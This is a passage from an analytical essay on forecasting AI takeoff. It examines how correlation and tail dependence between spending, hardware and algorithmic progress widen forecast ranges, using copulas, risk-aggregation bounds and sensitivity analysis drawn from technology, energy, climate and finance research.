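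Growth rates can therefore be correlated without any common factor. If the two research efforts in this example grew at independent, equally uncertain rates, the growth rates of knowledge would have a correlation of 0.6.

Pichler and colleagues estimated β from patent growth over three lengths of time.

| Growth measured over | β | Typical unexplained difference in growth (natural-log points) |
|---|---|---|
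| 1 year | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 5 years | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 10 years | 0.94 | 0.54 |

These values of β are high. In a domain that never cited itself, patents would grow 0.94 points faster over ten years for each additional point of growth in the domains it cited. But unlike the comparison with random links, these estimates could include nationwide swings in patenting. The unexplained differences are also large, typically 0.54 log points over ten years, or a factor of about 1.7, so linked domains still grow independently to a considerable extent.

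The links also improved forecasts. Predictability improved by an average of 28% over models that treated each domain separately when Pichler and colleagues supplied the future growth of the cited domains, and by 20% when they used only past data. If progress in chips and algorithms is linked, an analyst could similarly use early signs of faster progress in chips to revise a forecast for algorithms.

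These results only indirectly support the premise that AI growth factors move together. Patent counts measure inventive activity, and a domain can produce many patents without much improvement in cost or performance. Spending, another growth factor, isn't a technological domain. The results also don't show whether linked domains reach their extremes together, because the model assumes normally distributed errors and uses the same β for booms, slumps and ordinary years.

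Shared demand can also link technologies that have little science in common. Farmer and Lafond point out that hard drives and transistors depend on different physics, but computers need both storage and processing. Transistor costs fell by 0.50 natural-log points a year and hard drive costs by 0.58, much faster than for almost everything else in their data. But similar long-run rates don't show that the two costs fell faster or slower in the same years.

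According to *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023), researchers are still uncertain how technology shocks spread from one sector to another and affect innovation there.

### Correlated progress and the value of diversification

Investors can reduce risk by funding several technologies, but only if the technologies don't all do badly at the same time. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2017) combines this standard idea from finance with Wright's law. In its model, a planner divides production between two technologies that can replace each other, such as two sources of energy. The cost of each falls as the planner produces more of it, and a random shock then raises or lowers that cost. The planner wants a low expected total cost and a low variance.

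A technology improves more with production if it gets all the orders, but uncertainty is a reason to split them between technologies. The next table shows both effects for two identical technologies, using the initial cost, experience and demand from Way and colleagues' main example. Each technology's shock has a standard deviation of 1 in natural logs.

| Production | Expected cost | Variance if independent | Variance if correlated at 0.5 |
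|---|---|---|---|
| All in one technology | 3.81 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| Split evenly | 4.66 | 18.7 | 25.7 |

Splitting production raises the expected cost by 22%. It lowers the variance by 25% if the shocks are independent, but raises it if their correlation is 0.5. Way and colleagues likewise find that correlation makes the best portfolio more specialised. They suggest that shocks could be correlated in practice because the same innovation can make both technologies cheaper.

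Learning can also make the best portfolio change abruptly. In one example, the planner should favour the first technology until the second one's learning exponent reaches about 0.71, then switch most production to the second. Near that point, two very different portfolios are almost equally good. In an example close to this point, a correlation of −0.1 was enough to remove the second local optimum.

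Way and colleagues assume these correlations rather than estimating them from data. The shocks are jointly normal, so the model has no tail dependence unless they are perfectly correlated.

The model's two technologies are substitutes, whereas AI's three growth factors multiply one another, so the model doesn't apply to them directly. It is a better fit for the choice between rival approaches to building AI. If learning leads most developers to concentrate on one approach, chip designers may optimise for it and investors may base their plans on it. Disappointing results from that approach could then slow algorithmic progress, hardware improvement and spending growth together, because the choice to specialise would have given them a common factor.

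### Dependence through scenarios

In energy forecasting, a scenario for how quickly countries adopt clean technologies can link the technologies' costs. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) forecasts the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. Its method builds on tests against the histories of more than 50 technologies. The forecasts depend on how much of each technology is deployed, and the paper includes the uncertainty about each technology in its estimates of the whole energy system's cost under three scenarios.

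In a scenario with rapid deployment of all four technologies, learning makes all four cheaper. Their costs are therefore correlated across scenarios, even if the random shocks within each scenario are independent. Averaging over the scenarios would include this correlation, which the range within a single scenario leaves out.

A forecaster could treat AI investment in the same way, with separate scenarios for a boom, steady growth and a funding crisis. Each scenario would set the growth of spending and adjust the growth of hardware and algorithms to match. The correlation between these factors would depend on how much the scenarios differ and how likely each one is. Energy forecasters can often leave those probabilities open because governments can choose how fast to deploy, but a forecaster needs them to produce a takeoff distribution.

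Energy forecasts have also systematically underestimated the technologies most important for cutting emissions, according to Wagenvoort's (2026) doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*. The thesis identifies biases in the usual ways of fitting S-curves, which describe growth that starts out exponential and then levels off. If forecasters apply the same biased method to every technology, their errors will be correlated even if the technologies progress independently. Davidson's estimates for all three AI growth factors could similarly be low because they share a cautious method of extrapolation, as well as because one investment boom affected all three factors.

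Climate economics offers a closer mathematical parallel to takeoff models, because total economic output is population multiplied by output per person. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) examined uncertainty about population, productivity and climate sensitivity (the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) in several climate-economy models. It estimated probability distributions for carbon dioxide concentrations, temperature, economic damage and the social cost of carbon (the damage from emitting one more tonne).

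*Modeling Uncertainty in Climate Change*, the working paper from the same project, found that uncertainty about the inputs mattered more than differences between the models. Takeoff models also produce very different results when their input ranges change. But they may differ from one another in structure more than climate models do, because some hold compute fixed and others let it grow with the economy.

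Dependence between population and productivity would affect the spread of total output, just as dependence between the factors of effective compute affects its spread. If population and productivity growth were equally uncertain, a correlation of 0.5 would widen the range for total growth by 22%. But a heavy tail in damages or temperature wouldn't be good evidence of such dependence, because a heavy-tailed distribution for climate sensitivity could produce that tail even if all three inputs were independent.

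### Growth across countries

Economists have studied dependence between countries more thoroughly than dependence between technologies. In *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2022) used data on GDP per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 to estimate a model in which unobserved common factors link countries' long-run growth. They found "convergence clubs", groups of countries whose growth is correlated, and few correlations otherwise. Some countries approach the others so slowly that a century of data might not show it.

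The model gives a joint forecast for all the countries over the next 100 years. Müller and colleagues report that pooling information across countries narrowed the prediction intervals compared with using each country's history alone, although they were still very wide.

This is consistent with the claim that dependence widens forecasts, because the two results concern different quantities. If countries resemble one another, evidence from one helps to forecast another, which narrows the range for each country. Dependence still makes the range for the world total wider than it would be if the same countries were independent.

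If spending and algorithmic progress have a correlation of 0.5, learning the exact growth rate of spending would reduce the standard deviation for algorithmic progress from 0.20 to 0.17 orders of magnitude.

Leaving out dependence can also make forecasts less accurate. *Adding Space to the International Business Cycle* (Abate, 2019) models national growth with both common shocks, which affect many countries directly, and spatial effects, through which growth in one country influences growth in others. Omitting either one made out-of-sample forecasts markedly worse. Someone forecasting AI takeoff could likewise distinguish an investment boom that raises every growth factor from a chip improvement that speeds up algorithm research.

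None of the main results from the studies of energy, climate and national growth concerns tail dependence. For example, the existence of convergence clubs does not show whether a severe enough shock would bring the clubs together.

### From many technologies to three growth factors

Correlation matters much more for an average of 113 countries than for an average of three growth factors. The next table shows the standard deviation of the average growth rate as a share of a single component's standard deviation, when all components are equally uncertain.

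| Dependence | 3 components | 113 components |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 9% |
| Correlation of 0.5 within groups of about 11 | not applicable | 23% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 82% | 71% |

A correlation of 0.5 between every pair makes the range 7.5 times as wide for 113 components but only 1.41 times as wide for three, because independent shocks cancel much less across so few. A large effect in a study of many countries or technologies therefore doesn't imply an equally large effect on a takeoff forecast.

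Dependence is also harder to measure with only three factors. Pichler and colleagues could compare hundreds of domains within each year and check the result against random links, while AI researchers have three pairs of growth factors and a few years of data. They could divide algorithms or hardware into smaller parts, but many of those parts would share the same measurements.

The speed of AI progress is a further obstacle. Only five of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies improved by more than 0.3 natural-log points a year: transistors, computer memory, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Another 39 were chemicals and metals, most of which improved by less than 0.1 points a year. AI hardware, at 0.41, is within the range of the five fastest, but AI algorithms, at 1.10 (3× a year), are above it. Slow industries have time to adjust to a shock, whereas in AI the same shock could affect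 every part of development before chipmakers can expand or researchers can change direction.

Farmer and Lafond also had to select technologies that were improving. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose improvement wasn't statistically significant, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. Dropping them was reasonable for a study of forecasting progress, but it leaves out many of the cases most relevant to a slow takeoff. Even among the remaining technologies, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted at long horizons, though the bias was statistically detectable only for forecasts of more than 11 years.

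Forecasters extrapolate trends in AI spending, chips and algorithms because all three have grown quickly. The history of these trends contains no shared slump, so it can't show how closely they would move together in one. Transistors and solar panels didn't do the research that improved them, so their records can't show how growth factors depend on one another once AI does most of the research.

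## Estimating dependence and forecasting without knowing it

The argument's third premise is that growth factors stay dependent in the extremes. Data could in principle settle this. Suppose a researcher had ten yearly figures for growth in AI spending and ten for algorithmic progress, about as many as the record allows, and found a correlation of 0.5 between the two.

### What ten years of data can show

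A sample correlation has lopsided errors because it can't exceed 1. Statisticians usually deal with this by using the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near its ends:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

Here r is the sample correlation. If the two factors are jointly normal and the years are independent, the error in z is roughly normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n observations. A sample correlation of 0.5 gives z = 0.549, and ten observations give a standard error of 0.378. The 95% interval for z is therefore 0.549 ± 1.96 × 0.378, or −0.19 to 1.29. Reversing the transformation gives an interval for the correlation of −0.19 to 0.86.

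That interval covers very different forecasts. In the running example, the chance of growth above 100× a year would be about 1 in 165,000 if every pair of factors had the correlation at the low end, and about 1 in 150 if every pair had the one at the high end. With a sample correlation of 0.5, the researcher would need 16 years of data for the interval to exclude zero, and about 215 years to estimate the correlation to within 0.1.

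Tail dependence is far harder to estimate. On average, only 0.5 of ten observations fall above a factor's 95th percentile, and there is a 60% chance that none do. Lowering the threshold to the 80th percentile yields two observations on average, but the copulas differ less there, and two observations are too few to distinguish them. With a correlation of 0.5, if one factor is above its 80th percentile, the chance that the other is too is 44% under a Gaussian copula and 60% under the earlier mixture of independent and comonotone factors.

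At the 95th percentile, the corresponding figures were 24% for the Gaussian copula and 34% for a t copula with four degrees of freedom. To separate these figures by two standard errors, a researcher would need about 80 years in which spending growth was in its top 5%, and so about 1,600 years of data. A test that used the whole sample would need fewer years, but still far more than ten.

*Risk Aggregation and Diversification* (2023) notes that even financial data contain too few tail observations. A joint normal distribution can fit a dataset well as a whole and still give poor estimates of simultaneous extremes, so a good fit to ten ordinary years of AI progress would be little evidence that a model estimates those extremes well. The third premise has to rest on arguments about causes, because the record of AI progress can neither confirm nor refute it.

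### Why more data points add less than they seem to

Quarterly figures would turn ten observations into forty. Treated as independent, forty observations with a correlation of 0.5 give a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.70, which seems to rule out zero. But neighbouring quarters resemble each other, since a lab that is hiring quickly in March is probably still doing so in June. If both series have a correlation of φ between neighbouring periods, which fades steadily over longer gaps, the number of independent observations they are worth is roughly

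n × (1 − φ²)/(1 + φ²)

With φ = 0.8, forty quarters of data are equivalent to about nine independent observations. Even yearly data may need this correction. If neighbouring years had a correlation of 0.45, as Farmer and Lafond's technology data suggest, ten years of data would be equivalent to between six and seven independent observations, and the interval would widen to about −0.45 to 0.92.

Quarterly data can also miss slow effects, such as the effect of chip research on price-performance. The quarterly correlation could be near zero even if investment strongly affects hardware in the long run.

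Adding more AI models helps researchers measure each year's progress more accurately, which is useful because random measurement error pulls a sample correlation towards zero. But a hundred models released over ten years still provide only ten years of data, because they share the same ten years of investment, chips and published research. Adding models also doesn't remove the negative correlation that arises when researchers estimate algorithmic progress by subtracting compute growth from a total.

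### Modelling the shared cause

A forecaster who can't estimate dependence can try to derive it from the causes that growth factors share. In the running example, suppose the investment climate explains 80% of the variance in spending growth, 30% in algorithmic progress and 20% in hardware progress, and separate causes explain the rest. The correlation between two factors is then the square root of the product of their shares, which is 0.49 for spending and algorithms. The standard deviation of total growth is 0.32 OOM a year, close to the 0.335 that came from assuming a correlation of 0.5 between every pair.

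The three shares are guesses, but they are easier to argue about than a correlation. Someone who knows how labs set their research budgets may have a view on whether 30% is too high.

Modelling the cause also lets forecasters treat slumps and booms differently. Suppose the factors are usually independent, but there is a 5% chance of a long funding crisis. In a crisis, median spending growth falls to zero, algorithmic progress to 0.25 OOM a year and hardware progress to 0.12 OOM a year, while the spreads stay the same. The chance of total growth below 2× a year rises from 0.16% to 2.1%, but the chance of growth above 30× a year barely changes, from 4.7% to 4.5%.

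The crisis creates a correlation of only 0.12 between spending and algorithms, so a forecaster who relied on a measured correlation could easily miss this thirteenfold increase in the slow tail.

This approach misses any causes the forecaster hasn't thought of. It can also make the dependence look like a result of the model, when the forecaster set it by choosing the shares and the crisis probability.

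### Imposing a copula and varying it

It is simpler to choose a copula directly, run the forecast, and then change the copula to see how the forecast changes. The next table shows the results for the chance of growth above 100× a year in the running example. Growth that fast would cross Davidson's 4 OOMs in under two years.

| Correlation between every pair | Gaussian copula | Mixture of independent and comonotone |
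|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 0.07% | 0.23% |
| 0.5 | 0.23% | 0.45% |
| 0.75 | 0.51% | 0.67% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The mixture gives the same answer at a correlation of 0.25 as the Gaussian copula does at 0.5. Someone who varied only the correlation or only the type of copula would see just part of the uncertainty.

Forecasters can't choose the tail dependence of each pair of growth factors independently. Suppose hardware and algorithms each have a tail dependence coefficient of 0.8 with spending. When spending booms, each fails to boom 20% of the time, so all three boom together at least 60% of the time. The coefficient between hardware and algorithms must therefore be at least 0.6.

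Two risk modellers at Zurich Insurance Group asked Embrechts and colleagues a question of this kind: how strongly can one variable depend on several others that have no tail dependence among themselves? The question led to their paper on compatible tail-dependence coefficients. If spending is equally tail-dependent on hardware and algorithms, which have no tail dependence on each other, each coefficient can be at most 0.5. Extreme growth in hardware and in algorithms would almost never coincide, so each could accompany at most half of the extreme growth in spending.

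The paper's main theorem suggests a way to avoid such contradictions. A table of pairwise coefficients is possible exactly when it can be derived from a set of probabilities, one for each combination of factors that could be extreme together. A forecaster can start by choosing those probabilities, for example by deciding how often a spending boom would come with a hardware boom alone, an algorithm boom alone, both or neither. The resulting coefficients are consistent as long as each factor is equally likely to boom overall.

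### Asking for conditional judgements

Few experts have an opinion about a correlation coefficient, but many could answer a question such as "If spending growth is at its 95th percentile, what is your median for algorithms?" In the running example, spending at its 95th percentile grows 4.4× a year. An expert who thinks the factors are independent should stay at 3×. Under a Gaussian copula, any other answer implies a correlation of

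ρ = (answer in OOMs a year − 0.477)/0.329

where 0.329 is 1.645 standard deviations of algorithmic growth. An answer of 4× implies a correlation of 0.38 and an answer of 5× implies 0.67. If hardware is independent of both, moving from the lower answer to the higher one raises the chance of total growth above 100× from 0.07% to 0.17%. An expert who rounds to the nearest whole number may therefore change the forecast by a factor of more than two.

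This question reveals little about tail dependence. At a correlation of 0.25, the right answer is about 3.6× under a Gaussian copula and 3.7× under the mixture, and no expert could tell those apart. It helps to also ask for the probability that algorithms exceed their 95th percentile, given that spending exceeds its 95th. At the same correlation, this probability is 12% under the Gaussian copula and 29% under the mixture. People may find it hard to judge, but the two values are far enough apart for a rough answer to be useful.

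Asking about slumps separately would show whether the expert expects them to spread more readily than booms. Reversing the question provides a check. If algorithms are at their 95th percentile, growing 6.4× a year, a correlation of 0.38 implies a median of 3.1× for spending. Even an expert who thinks that money drives research, and not the reverse, should raise the spending estimate from 2.5×, because unusually fast algorithmic progress is a sign that investment was probably high.

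### Bounds over all possible dependence

A forecaster can also assume nothing about dependence and work out the range of results that the three separate distributions allow. Actuarial Review's *VaR can misbehave* calls it a reasonable first guess that comonotone factors give the most extreme result, and this is true of the variance. Comonotone factors have the highest correlation that their distributions permit, so every covariance is as large as possible.

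It is wrong about quantiles. In the running example, the 95th percentile of total growth is 51× a year when the factors are comonotone. The fastest of the top 5% of draws are far above that level, because the factors' highest growth rates all coincide, while the slowest are only just above it.

If the three factors stay in their top 5% together but the order of algorithms within that group is reversed, the fastest algorithmic progress comes with the slowest of the exceptional growth rates for hardware and spending. This makes the totals more even and raises the lowest of them, which is the 95th percentile, to 68×.

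No arrangement can raise it above 75×. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues, 2014), a paper on banking regulation, explains that the worst quantile is at most the sum of the components' expected shortfalls, where a component's expected shortfall is its average value beyond the chosen percentile. For a normal distribution, the average of the top 5% is 2.06 standard deviations above the median, which gives 1.05 + 2.06 × 0.40 = 1.88 OOMs a year, or 75×.

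| Dependence | 95th percentile of growth | 5th percentile of takeoff time (4 OOMs) | 95th percentile of takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30× | 2.7 years | 6.3 years |
| Comonotone | 51× | 2.3 years | 10.2 years |
| Most extreme possible | 68× to 75× | 2.1 to 2.2 years | 15 to 18 years |

The most extreme arrangement also raises the chance of growth above 100×, from 0.9% with comonotone factors to between 1.8% and 2.3%. Anyone who accepts the three separate distributions can't put the chance above 2.3%, whatever they believe about dependence.

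Reversing the order within the top 5% does not change that group's average growth in OOMs, because it only changes how the same growth rates are paired. *Weak comonotonicity* (2018) shows more generally that comonotone variables always maximise the expected shortfall of a sum, though other arrangements can match them. It also shows that comonotonicity is neither necessary nor sufficient for the worst quantile.

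The difference can be much larger with heavy tails. Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues consider eight losses, each with probability (1 + x)⁻² of exceeding x. The 99.9th percentile of the total is 245 if the losses are comonotone, but with other kinds of dependence it can be as low as 31 or as high as 465. Banks often treat the comonotone figure as an upper limit and then deduct 10% to 30% for diversification. With normal tails, the comonotone figure gets closer to the worst case at higher percentiles.

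Knowing the correlation wouldn't necessarily narrow these bounds, because the worst quantile depends only on how the factors line up within the tail. The factors can be arranged in almost any way across the other 95% of outcomes, including one that brings the overall correlation down to zero. Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf (2013) found in *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* that knowing dependence is positive typically lowers the upper bound only slightly. Information about the joint distribution of some of the components can lower it much more.

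For AI, such information could come from direct measurements of compute growth, which combines hardware and spending. An exact formula gives the worst quantile of a sum of two variables. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, trace the problem to Andrei Kolmogorov and the first solutions to Makarov and Rüschendorf, who worked independently. If the forecaster knows that hardware and spending are independent, so that compute growth has a standard deviation of 0.158, the worst 95th percentile given by the formula falls to about 56×.

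Bounds that hold under any dependence can be too wide to act on, because they include cases that are hard to believe. Total growth would be exactly 11.25× in every draw if fast algorithmic progress always came with equally slow growth in hardware and spending combined, but nobody believes that it does. The dependence pattern behind the 68× figure also looks contrived, although an investment boom in which labs had to choose between chips and researchers might resemble it slightly.

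### Which input matters most

Forecasters with limited time want to know which uncertainty to reduce first. Variance-based sensitivity analysis measures how much of the variance in a model's result would disappear, on average, if someone learned one input exactly. This share is the input's first-order Sobol index:

S = 1 − (average variance remaining after learning the input)/(total variance)

Tadepalli applies it to a yes-or-no result, whether AI research keeps accelerating on fixed compute. Coding yes as 1 and no as 0 gives a variance of 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of that variance. Knowing the rate often nearly determines the result, since acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

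The growth of research staff accounts for 11% of the variance, and no other input accounts for more than 2%. Learning the values of all five inputs other than efficiency progress would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions, because whether a given rate of efficiency progress is fast enough depends on the other inputs, particularly on how quickly research staff grew.

These shares have a clear meaning because Tadepalli draws his inputs independently. When inputs are dependent, learning one also gives information about the others, and the analysis counts the same variance more than once. According to *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022), first-order indices can then overstate or understate an input's contribution and can add up to more than 1.

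They add up to almost 2 in the running example. The next table applies formulas from *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) to total growth in OOMs a year. The last three columns use a correlation of 0.5 between every pair.

| Factor | Share if independent | Removed by learning it first | Removed by learning it last | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
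| Hardware | 4% | 45% | 1% | 18% |
| Spending | 35% | 67% | 13% | 35% |
| Algorithms | 62% | 80% | 24% | 47% |
| Total | 100% | 192% | 39% | 100% |

Learning the growth rate of hardware first would remove 45% of the variance, almost entirely because it is correlated with the growth rates of spending and algorithms. For someone who already knew those two rates, learning the hardware rate would remove almost no further variance.

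The Shapley effect is a compromise borrowed from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's winnings among its members. It averages an input's contribution over every order in which a researcher could learn the inputs, of which there are six here. The effects are never negative and always add up to 100%.

Iooss and Prieur show that an input can have a positive Shapley effect even if the model never uses it, so Shapley effects don't measure causes. For example, if the result depends on only one input, an unused input that has a correlation of 0.5 with that input is assigned 12.5% of the variance. The best factor to measure first is the one that would remove the largest share of the variance if we learned it first, which isn't always the one with the largest Shapley effect. But if an input's Shapley effect is near zero, we can safely keep that input at a fixed value.

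A sensitivity analysis of total growth would also not show the effect of the correlation itself. If a forecaster treats the correlation as another uncertain input, its first-order index is exactly zero, because average growth in OOMs does not depend on it. Yet going from independent to comonotone factors multiplies the variance by about 2.5. To see the correlation's effect, the forecaster has to compare the tail probabilities directly, as the table of copulas does.

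### The objection about false precision

A critic could say that modelling dependence adds false precision. The data can't distinguish one copula from another, so a forecaster who picks one and reports a 0.23% chance of growth above 100× is presenting a guess as a calculation. Extra parameters also give the forecaster more ways to adjust the result towards the answer they expected. The critic would rather draw the factors independently and admit that the model is crude.

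Drawing growth factors independently is also a choice of copula, one that sets every correlation and every tail dependence coefficient to exactly zero. In their response to the banking rules, Embrechts and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate a quantile of a sum from the distributions of its components without a joint model. A simulation that reports a 95th percentile of 30× therefore contains such a model, even if its author never thought about dependence. Ten observations with a sample correlation of 0.5 are compatible with a true correlation of zero, but they are just as compatible with 0.75.

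Assuming that AI's growth factors are independent probably makes the tails too thin, because the evidence on shared capital and on compute for experiments makes positive dependence more likely than negative. Independence could be a sensible default if the two were equally likely.

The critic is right about how forecasters should report their results. The chance of growth above 100× ranges from 0.01% to 0.9% depending on the copula and the correlation, so a forecaster who quotes a single figure hides how much it depends on judgement. The objection is stronger against a tail dependence coefficient than against a correlation, because experts can argue about whether investment affects both chips and algorithms, but hardly anyone has grounds for choosing a coefficient of 0.25 over 0.5. The 90% interval depends much less on that choice, so a forecaster can calculate it with one moderate correlation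 and give a range of probabilities for extreme outcomes.
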